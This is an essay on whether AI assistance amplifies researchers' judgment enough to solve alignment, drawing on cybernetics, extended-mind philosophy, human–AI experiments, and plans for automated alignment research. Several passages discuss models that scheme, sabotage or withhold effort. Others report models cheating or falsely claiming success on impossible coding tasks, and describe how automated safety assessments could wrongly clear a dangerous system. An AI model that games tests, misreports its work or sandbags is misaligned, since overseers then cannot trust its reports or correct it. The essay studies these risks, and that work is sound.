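# Whether AI-assisted human reasoning is intelligence amplification that could solve alignment

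## What intelligence amplification means and how to test for it

Intelligence amplification means using a tool or treatment to make a person better at thinking, while the person still does the judging. The idea dates from the 1950s. It matters again because AI systems now help researchers read, calculate, program and argue, and some people hope this help will make researchers good enough to solve the alignment problem.

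The alignment problem is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behavior rule by rule. People or automatic checks score a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score only approximates what people want. A system can learn to produce answers that look right to whoever scores them, or to behave well only in conditions that resemble its training. People can notice this and correct the scoring as long as they can tell good work from bad. Once they can no longer evaluate the work, they lose that means of correction, and nobody has yet found a dependable replacement.

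Alignment research depends heavily on researchers' judgment in choosing questions, telling good arguments and results from bad ones, and deciding how confident to be. If AI assistance improves that judgment, there is reason to hope it could help them solve alignment. But researchers who let the AI make these judgments for them are relying on the kind of system whose reliability they set out to establish.

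### Where the idea comes from

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, began with ordinary amplifiers. A crane driver moves a handle and an engine lifts the load. The driver's effort does none of the lifting, since the energy comes from coal or oil. Ashby called this supplementation and compared it to a boy who can lift big weights because his father does the lifting. He then applied the idea to thinking, arguing that solving a problem is largely a matter of picking the right item out of a set, so intelligence may amount to "power of appropriate selection". A person can make a small selection that sets off a much larger one. For example, correcting a water bath's temperature up or down 100 times a day for a year takes 36,500 two-way choices, or 36,500 bits. If the owner can build a thermostat to do this with 1,000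 bits of selection, the owner's power of selection has grown about 36-fold.

The owner only chooses and builds the machine, which then runs without further attention. By the definition above, that is automation, because the machine does the task, including the judgment, and the person receives the result. Ashby knew that the word "amplifier" was being used in two senses. He wrote that the designer of a crane has to remember that the power comes from somewhere else, while the user should think of the crane as if it really amplified. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI's conclusions are sound is in the designer's position.

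Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, left the person far more to do. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He proposed that computers take over the preparation, while people set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria, evaluate the results and handle the rare situations that no program had foreseen. He contrasted this with automated systems, whose remaining operators mostly do what engineers failed to automate and are there "more to help than to be helped". He did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines might well outdo the brain at most things eventually,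 and thought the interim could last 10 years or 500.

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, listed faster and better comprehension as separate gains, and likewise faster and better solutions. He described an architect at a screen, working with a computer that he called a "clerk". The architect thinks up the layout, and the computer draws it from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. For Engelbart, the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained person with language, methods and equipment, while the person's native intelligence stayed the same. He also advised pursuing the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and using them to reach the next ones, which is close to what people now hope for from AI-assisted alignment research.

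### Changing the brain, using a tool, handing over the task

Discussions of amplification often fail to distinguish between biological enhancement, thinking with a tool, and automation. Biological enhancement could alter the brain itself through a drug, a genetic change or an implant, and some people propose it as a plan for alignment. A person can also think with a tool that stays outside the head. In automation, the person hands over the task.

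Whether a calculator amplifies or automates depends on which task one has in mind. Someone who uses a calculator to multiply 4,817 by 362 has handed over the multiplication completely. But the multiplication is usually part of a larger task. The person chose the numbers, knows what the product is for, and can see that it should come to about 1.7 million, so an answer of 17 million would stand out. Calculators may also have a downside. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the protocol of a randomized experiment with college students, mentions the old worry that they hinder arithmetic literacy.

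A chess engine plays better than any human, but whether it amplifies a player's thinking depends on how the player uses it. A player who goes through a lost game with the engine to find out why a move failed is using it as a tool for thinking, while one who plays the engine's first choice every time is leaving the thinking to the engine. Many uses fall somewhere in between, such as looking at the engine's three best moves and picking the one whose plan makes sense. That player is still using judgment, but may play worse than if they had followed the engine's first choice.

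When an AI writes a whole mathematical proof, the proving is automated, though the mathematician may still have chosen the theorem. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step, so the proof can be shown to be correct even if nobody understands it. If the mathematician then studies the proof and learns a method from it, some amplification follows. Most questions in alignment research have no such checker. For example, no program can certify that an argument for the safety of a future system has considered everything that matters.

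Licklider expected that analysts would find it hard to separate the person's and the computer's contributions, as when both come up with relevant precedents and the computer's suggestion matches the person's hunch. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined "midtended" for a related case, in which generative AI takes part in a creative process that the person's own mind would otherwise have directed. If a language model finishes a sentence and the writer accepts it, it may be impossible to say whether the writer had that thought or merely approved it.

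### When a tool counts as part of the thinker

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that the line between thinker and tool is drawn in the wrong place. They opened with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit, which is a part of thinking. If a brain implant did the same rotation, most people would call it cognition, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason not to call it cognition when it happens outside the skull.

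Their best-known case concerns memory. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the address even before he looked. Clark and Chalmers named four features that make the case clear: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can easily access the information, he endorses it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, though they were less sure that this last feature is necessary. Losing the notebook would reduce Otto's competence, just as losing part of his brain would.

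On this view, criticizing AI assistance because people do worse without it is as odd as testing Inga's memory by removing part of it. Clark applies the view to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he says that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature.

The usual reply is that a person who cannot check a tool is only trusting it. In an example from Clark and Chalmers, Twin Otto has written down 51st Street by mistake, and he consults his notebook, believes it, and walks to the wrong place. His belief is as extended as Otto's, but nothing about using the notebook helps him notice the error. An AI system's answer is in a weaker position than an entry in either notebook, because the user did not write it and may never have been able to assess it. According to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark doubted that access to Google was enough to extend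 the mind, because people evaluate what Google returns.

The more automatically a researcher endorses an AI system's output, the better the system qualifies as part of the researcher's mind, but the less that output gets checked. *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* softens this trade-off a little by noting that the conditions allow some scrutiny of the notebook, just as people sometimes question their own memories. But questioning a memory requires another source to compare it with. Even if the researcher and AI form a single thinker, we still need to know how often that thinker is wrong and who would discover its errors.

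### Four tests

Four measurements make the question more tractable:

1. Assisted gain: how much better does a person do with the AI than without it?
2. Complementarity: do the person and the AI together do better than either the person or the AI alone?
3. Retained ability: how well does a person who has used the AI do once it is gone?
4. Error independence: do different people's mistakes stay unrelated, so that they can catch one another's?

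Parts of this list appear in earlier work. Salomon (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated changes in performance that occur only while a person works with a tool from more general, longer-lasting changes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call assisted gain "human augmentation" and complementarity "human–AI synergy".

In an invented example, a researcher judges 100 claims alone and gets 70 right, an AI system gets 85 right, and the two together get 82. After six months of working with the system, the researcher judges a comparable set of 100 claims alone and gets 64. The assisted gain is 12 claims, which is what the researcher will notice. But the pair scored 3 below the AI alone, so complementarity fails, and retained ability has dropped by 6. The pair could have lost those 3 claims if the researcher overruled the AI nine times,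 correcting it in three cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in six. This example can't test error independence, which requires scores from at least two people.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that assisted gain, rather than complementarity, can be the relevant measure where full automation is ruled out for safety reasons or where the AI does not share human values. That is arguably the situation in alignment research, and the researcher in the example does improve from 70 to 82 with the AI's help. But the researcher cannot tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers well enough to do better than the AI alone. If the AI's errors were deliberate rather than accidental, there is little reason to think the researcher would be any better at finding them.

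The invented numbers resemble real results. In one experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. In another, which involved classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the combination 90 percent. Their pooled results from 106 experiments show the same pattern. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, complementarity will get harder to achieve as AI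 systems overtake the researchers who use them. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they used AI systems far weaker than today's, and in more than 95 percent of the setups a person made the final decision. The combination did better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved choosing among options, but its gain on creation tasks (0.19) was not distinguishable from zero.

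*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind those results and offers a more hopeful reading. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants got this feedback along with explanations of the AI's output, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.3 standard deviations, although the range of plausible values included zero. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it makes sense that people need to see an adviser's mistakes before they know when to overrule it. Alignment researchers seldom get that kind of feedback, and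 one who accepts a bad argument about how a future system will behave may not find out for years.

The meaning of a drop in retained ability is also open to dispute. Before chatbots were in wide use, the World Economic Forum (2021) published the view that technology has reduced the need for certain cognitive functions but not people's ability to perform them, and that the effects shown in experiments were temporary. In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) covered more than 500 studies and see early signs that generative AI may erode higher-order abilities, including people's capacity to monitor their own thinking, but they call this a hypothesis. What the tool does for its user may matter. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* distinguishes tools that fill a gap, like Otto's notebook, from tools that replace an ability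 the person already has, as satellite navigation can replace navigating a city oneself. An AI that judges arguments for an experienced researcher is of the second kind. Losing the ability might be tolerable if the tool were always available and always right, but the researcher needs that same ability to check whether it is right.

Error independence matters more for the research community than for the individual. Science relies on people catching what their colleagues missed. Two reviewers who each miss three flaws in ten will both miss about one in ten if their mistakes are unrelated, but three in ten if they miss the same ones. If everyone consulted the same AI, a field could therefore get worse at finding its remaining errors even as every member became more accurate.

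### Why speed is not yet judgment

Suppose a computer had instantly done all the preparatory work in Licklider's diary. A hundred hours of work would have taken 15, a speed uplift (output per hour with the tool divided by output per hour without it) of nearly seven, but his judgment in those 15 hours would have been the same as before. The researcher in the invented example, working alone at 70 percent accuracy but nearly seven times as fast, would get through about 670 claims in the time that 100 used to take. The researcher would be wrong about roughly 200 of them instead of 30, and the extra speed would not help identify which ones.

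Speed can improve judgment indirectly. Licklider admitted that clerical feasibility, more than intellectual capability, determined "to an embarrassingly great extent" what he attempted. Someone free of that constraint might choose better questions, or run more experiments and learn from the results. But they might also do more of the same work. A test therefore has to examine the questions people choose and the conclusions they reach, because hours saved are a poor proxy for either.

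### Random assignment and selection effects

In the invented example, the researcher's score fell from 70 to 64, but the later claims may have been harder, or the researcher may have been tired. A randomized controlled trial accounts for such differences by randomly assigning people or tasks to a group that uses the AI or a comparison group that doesn't. If researchers in the comparison group also drop to 64 after six months, the AI did not cause the drop. Ashby, who credited the statistician Ronald Fisher with the method, explained that whatever decides the assignment need not be random in itself, as long as it is unrelated to what the experimenter is studying. Yesterday's price of a gold share could be used in an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not in one on the financial system.

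Without random assignment, comparisons are open to selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people who take part, or the tasks they submit, differ from the rest. Researchers who take up AI tools early may have been more productive already. People asked to report how AI helped them may remember the problems it solved and leave out the time they lost to plausible wrong answers. Random assignment does not remove every such effect, because researchers still choose what to study. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks in their 106 experiments may not resemble the ways people use AI outside the laboratory.

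## The theoretical case for and against relying on assisted researchers

No randomized trial can show whether AI-assisted researchers would solve alignment, because nobody has solved it and there are no successes to count. People with plans for solving it therefore argue from premises. Some want to enhance researchers biologically, some want to keep a person in charge of a language model, and some want AI systems to do the research. All of these plans, even the last, depend on human judgment, though they use it for quite different things.

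### Enhancing the researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, do not think today's researchers are up to the problem. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reason roughly like this:

1. Alignment is solvable in principle, but people are nowhere near solving it.
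2. At present levels of ability, a researcher's belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they have one.
3. A mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone, so researchers cannot learn from failed attempts as they do in other sciences.
4. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalizations and stop being systematically overconfident.
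5. Such people would have the same basic motives as everyone else, so nobody would need to align them first.
6. They would still need years or decades, so the AI companies have to stop before the plan can work.

They compare the unreliable feeling of success to alchemy. Alchemists sincerely thought they were learning to turn lead into gold, and they lacked the skill to notice that they weren't. In most fields this is tolerable, because people eventually discover their mistakes. Yudkowsky has extended the complaint from individuals to institutions. He has written that he no longer expects this civilization to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, adding researchers or speeding them up would mostly produce more work that nobody can judge. Policymakers would also be unable to tell whether his own assessment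 is sound, which is a problem for his campaigning. Slow progress so far may be weaker evidence for pessimism than it seems. Few people have tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them have similar backgrounds. If the members of a field share a wrong assumption, the field can seem stuck until someone drops it.

The case for enhancement depends most on the claim that it would improve calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, but this claim has the least support. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight hints in the evidence, long before satellite clocks could have shown that it was needed. But Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that led nowhere, and Isaac Newton practiced alchemy. Despite their great ability, neither man could tell which of his projects would succeed.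 Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that this is why they want people more capable than Einstein. Nobody has met such a person, so it is a conjecture that one would be better calibrated, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it very uncertain whether the plan would work.

The premise about motives seems stronger to me than it may sound, at least for modest enhancement.

People have long experience of judging other people, and *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page on the same website, adds that people have some chance of telling the kind from the "somewhat sociopathic". But some people have seized power despite sharing basic human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and they want enhancement to go slowly, with visibly altruistic candidates and an institution whose incentives discourage them from seizing power.

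Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human brainpower, gives a much shorter argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. This applies the reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced to expose bias toward the status quo. Benson-Tilsen says the argument is not really a proof. At most, it suggests that more intelligence would help, without showing how much or whether the benefit would arrive in time.

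Someone who thinks brilliant AI developers cause most of the danger might also answer yes to Benson-Tilsen's opening question. He replies that people trying to build powerful AI can fail and try again, while people trying to make it safe may get only one attempt. Thinking matters most where trial and error is too dangerous, so extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps development. He adds that smarter developers might see the danger sooner, but grants that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

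The reversal test does not carry over easily to AI assistance. Many people who worry about AI would say the risk would fall if AI tools vanished tomorrow, since AI developers use the tools too.

### Keeping a person in charge

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Kees and janus wanted researchers to use language models to extend their thinking while keeping full control of its direction. They had in mind base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Such models wander off the subject, contradict themselves and lose track of reality. Kees and janus argued that repairing these traits, which most developers treated as faults, brings a model closer to an autonomous agent with goals its users can't inspect, and also destroys much of its usefulness. A model that wanders can produce ideas a person would not have had, and the person can supply the goal, the memory of the longer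 argument and the contact with the world that the model lacks.

Their main example is Loom, a program that shows a model's possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user prunes the bad branches, picks a good one and generates more from there. This is close to Ashby's idea of amplifying selection. A user who picks one of four continuations 50 times has contributed 100 bits of selection, though the model wrote all the text.

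The plan therefore depends heavily on users' judgment, because they have to recognize good branches. If researchers can't tell a solution from an imitation, Loom will generate more imitations for them. Kees and janus hope the thinking itself will also improve somewhat, because a surprising suggestion can free someone who is stuck, and practice gives users a feel for how the model behaves. But they say much of their evidence is anecdotal. Their description of the person as "the only one steering" also needs qualifying, because the model determines which branches the person can choose from.

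Kees and janus worried that the arrangement, in which a person steers the model, would not last. An onboard computer that corrects a missile's course makes it more accurate, but each such improvement moves some of the aiming from the person to the machine. Similarly, someone could record how skilled users steer a model and train the next model to do it. Developers have largely done what Kees and janus advised against. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models now write almost all of the research code and do most of the reading of AI transcripts.

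Later proponents of using AI to support human reasoning begin with what people and institutions do badly, such as foresight, checking claims or reaching agreements, and then ask what software might help. Some of these tools would help a group catch its members' errors, so they would depend less on any one person's taste than Loom does. The proponents acknowledge that better coordination also helps cartels, and that people can use better foresight to gain power over those who lack it.

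### Automating the research

In 2022, while at OpenAI, Leike proposed building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. People would have to recognize good work rather than find the full solution themselves, and Leike thought evaluating an alignment idea was easier than coming up with one. He argued that if people could not evaluate such ideas, they could not safely adopt a human researcher's proposal either.

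In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the AI would take over one type of task after another, each small and self-contained, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole problem. Leike answered that researchers could put the broader goals into the prompt and train the system on whether its proposed direction looks good to a person, without waiting years to learn whether it was. That makes training faster, but the system learns to propose what looks promising to people, so any flaws in their judgment enter the training signal.

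In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) defines the goal as AI labor that safely does all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this is a better target than having people work out how to align superintelligence alone. Building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build this system too and would then have its help. They might also be able to build it even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence unaided. The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't show that either approach works, and Carlsmith lists many ways automation could fail. The field is young, so there are few examples and few experts to train the AI on. Companies may not spend enough time or money. The AI may sabotage the work or withhold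 its best efforts, or people may be unable to evaluate what it produces.

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. Readers of a human colleague's paper usually rely on both, since they have reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may have no such reason with an AI, so they have to rely more on the paper itself. This is a fair answer to Leike's point that people who can't judge AI proposals can't judge human ones. Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical research, where experiments give feedback, than about conceptual research, which people can often check only by thinking about it. Experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

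He also supports careful work on enhancing people, which might produce better researchers who have human values by default. But he worries that it would require holding back AI development for too long.

### How honest research could give a false all-clear

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI systems involved is trying to deceive anyone. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

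Bowkis and colleagues imagine a chain of systems. Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1, then estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They call this estimate an overall safety assessment. If it is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the first agent is not scheming.

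Producing the assessment involves fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People reliably judge whether a picture shows a bus without exact criteria, so a lack of criteria alone would not matter much. It is much harder to judge what a set of honesty tests implies about an AI that nobody has deployed. Researchers can't put the AI where it could do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to decide how much they can learn from its behavior in tests, its internal activity, or weaker models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Deciding which lines of research deserve more effort is also a fuzzy task. Researchers who work on capabilities (what AI systems can do) have an easier job, because a benchmark usually measures something close to what they want.

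Training makes errors on these tasks hard to see. Because it rewards answers that look right to whoever scores them, the errors that survive it will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give several further reasons to expect trouble:

- An AI may make mistakes that no person would make, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. It might put the words "scheming test" in a file name, for example, and so reveal the test to the model taking it.
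- It can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Its arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.
- Copies of one AI share training and internal parameters, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that AI systems already present failures as successes. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29 percent. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, and the figures don't measure how often a careful reviewer would believe a false claim of success.

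Even if every paper were correct within its stated uncertainty, someone would still have to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI behavior works. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial chance of scheming is 50 percent, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the results are independent, together they raise the odds against scheming to 1,024 to 1, which puts the risk at about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless and leave the risk at 50 percent. The overall risk is then about 5 percent, some fifty times the earlier figure. A reviewer could check all ten papers, find no mistakes, and still miss the risk created by their shared assumption.

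Science often recovers from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory led the field to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because a falsely reassuring assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw.

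None of this requires full automation. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people still set the direction and make the large judgments, while AI agents write code, build tests and monitor other models. AI-assisted researchers already work roughly this way. But the agents' tasks also involve small judgments, such as which behaviors to test for and how to present the results, and the person's larger judgments rest on them. Keeping a person in charge therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. On the other hand, human research has undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more of them in AI research, but they have not measured the difference.

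### Possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI systems for fuzzy tasks. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an AI might practice predicting the results of existing honesty tests so that it can later design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training won't teach what its designers intended, and nobody can directly check whether the skill has carried over. The alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to evaluate alone. In one version, two AI systems debate, and a person judges only the point that decides the dispute. But some of the smaller questions people have to judge will still be fuzzy, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

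Leike, replying to Pfau in the comments below his 2026 essay, agreed that shared errors are a concern. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, and he thinks most of the small judgments don't matter much. In the essay, he proposes compensating for poor taste with quantity by letting the models try many ideas, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones repeatedly. Replication would expose a lucky result or a coding mistake, but not a false assumption shared by every replication, which is the case Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about. Leike also acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite concentrating its oversight research on them for much of the year. He hopes much alignment research can avoid such tasks, because researchers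 have found ways to measure progress. The automated researchers tested in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) worked only on problems where progress could be measured.

Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that is itself betting on automated research. In their June 2026 announcement, the founders propose combining mathematical theory with experiments, so that false progress has to pass two different checks. This combination guards against shared errors better than replication does, because a proof and an experiment tend to fail for different reasons. The founders also want to organize the work around the taste of experienced researchers. People would still have to choose the definitions, which the founders suggest may be the hardest part of mathematics, and decide whether a simplified theory describes a real AI system.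 The founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

### How much faster judgment lets the work go

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that alignment research is short of judgment. He sorts the research into well-specified execution, open-ended technical work, formalization and strategic judgment. Formalization means turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deception exactly enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. In March 2026, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified execution within 6 to 12 months. He expected much less for formalization, with perhaps a twofold improvement from researchers testing their ideas in discussion with AI, and no dramatic change within 18 months. Three of the five research programs he considered explicitly said that they had not found the right precise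 questions. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin, so the twofold figure is an informed guess. New ways of checking claims about alignment, or a sudden general improvement in AI reasoning, could prove it wrong.

A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how a slow part limits the whole:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that the tool speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Take an invented project of 100 hours, with 60 for execution and 40 for judgment:

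| Execution | Judgment | Hours needed | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | unchanged | 6 + 40 = 46 | 2.17 |
| instantaneous | unchanged | 0 + 40 = 40 | 2.5 |
| 10 times faster | 1.5 times faster | 6 + 26.7 = 32.7 | 3.06 |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 6 + 20 = 26 | 3.85 |

Once execution is ten times faster, making it instantaneous adds little, and a modest gain in the speed of judgment adds more. The same arithmetic explains why Leike told Filan he wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks. If the remaining 1 percent takes as long as before, output can rise at most a hundredfold, and it rises only about ninefold if the automated 99 percent is ten times faster.

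Leike and Africa seem to disagree about how large the slow part is. Leike wrote in January 2026 that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of his team's research time. If that fraction were 5 percent, the maximum speed-up would be 20-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

The formula assumes that the parts are done one after another, that their shares of the work stay fixed, and that speeding up one part creates no extra work in another. AI assistance can violate all of these assumptions. If checking the AI's output added 10 hours of judgment to the project, the total in the table's first row would rise to 56 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.79. If quick experiments let researchers try ten ideas instead of deliberating over which one to try, they would need less judgment and the ceiling would rise.

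The formula also counts only the time spent on judgment, though the quality of that judgment may matter more. A decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether a year of work was worth doing, so Leike can be right about the hours even if Africa is right about the bottleneck. A team might finish ten projects a year, three of them useful. With a speed-up of 2.17 it finishes almost 22, but if the useful share falls from 30 to 13 percent, it still gets about three useful results. If the team instead works no faster but chooses projects well enough that six in ten are useful, it doubles its useful output. This example understates the stakes in alignment, where a wrong conclusion that people believe can do far more harm than a wasted project.

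### Who gains more from the same tools

Researchers who make AI systems more capable can use the same assistants as alignment researchers. Kees and janus called this the weakest link in their plan. They suggested keeping the best tools within the alignment community, but noted that this would get harder the better the tools worked.

Leike answered in 2023 that if both fields can automate equally, alignment benefits more because it is the smaller field. But equal speed-ups don't change the ratio between the fields. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, a tenfold speed-up gives the equivalent of 1,000 and 10,000 people. The smaller field gains more only if extra work on capabilities runs into diminishing returns sooner, which may be true. Leike raised this possibility himself when he said it was an open question how many easy efficiency gains remain.

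The speed-ups may not be equal either. If execution takes up 90 percent of capabilities research and 60 percent of alignment research, a tool that makes execution ten times faster speeds up capabilities research 5.3 times and alignment research 2.2 times. Those shares are invented, but the difference between them fits what Bowkis and colleagues say about feedback in the two fields. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems also slow the automation of capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. But he notes that the solutions may come too late and that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

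*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, disputes the assumption, common in this discussion, that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters have inferred from it that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural, and that useful automation depends on building up institutions. In a small example that Africa reports, Anthropic concluded that its AI systems lacked context and tools, so staff began putting their work into shared documents that the systems could read. Other institutional tasks, such as deciding who may delay a product when a safety result is ambiguous, will not get done simply because a better model comes out. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion page on enhancement offers a partial reply: designing treaties,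 rules and professional norms is also hard intellectual work, and smarter people might do it better. They would still need time to persuade others to adopt their designs.

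## Coding experiments and what programmers report

Estimating how much AI speeds up research as a whole requires knowing how much it speeds up execution, and in alignment research much of the execution is programming. Programming is also easier to time than most intellectual work, because a task has a clear end and other programmers often review the result. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, has measured AI's effect on programmers in several ways since 2025. Its figures range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold time saving, partly because AI has improved and partly because the figures measure different things.

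### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work that experienced programmers were going to do anyway. Earlier trials, some of them inside companies, had mostly found gains. Some reported speed-ups of 21 and 56 percent, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Others found gains of 14 to 51 percent by counting lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing.

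The METR team recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and the project contained more than a million lines of code. The trial went as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks in the project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it.
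2. A simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.
3. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. If not, the developer had to do without generative AI.
4. The developer finished the task, submitted it for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

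Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look good by splitting one task into three. The projects' strict reviewers also left them little room to save time by submitting poor work.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took about two hours each on average, and those with AI allowed took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The raw difference was 34 percent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, and the 19 percent figure corrects for that.

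Screen recordings gave some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output, or apparently doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well. Some said the AI lacked knowledge about the project that nobody had written down.

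Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some support for five: the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unwritten knowledge, unreliable AI output, and too much optimism about AI. They warn that the trial was too small to test these explanations properly. Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the result. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

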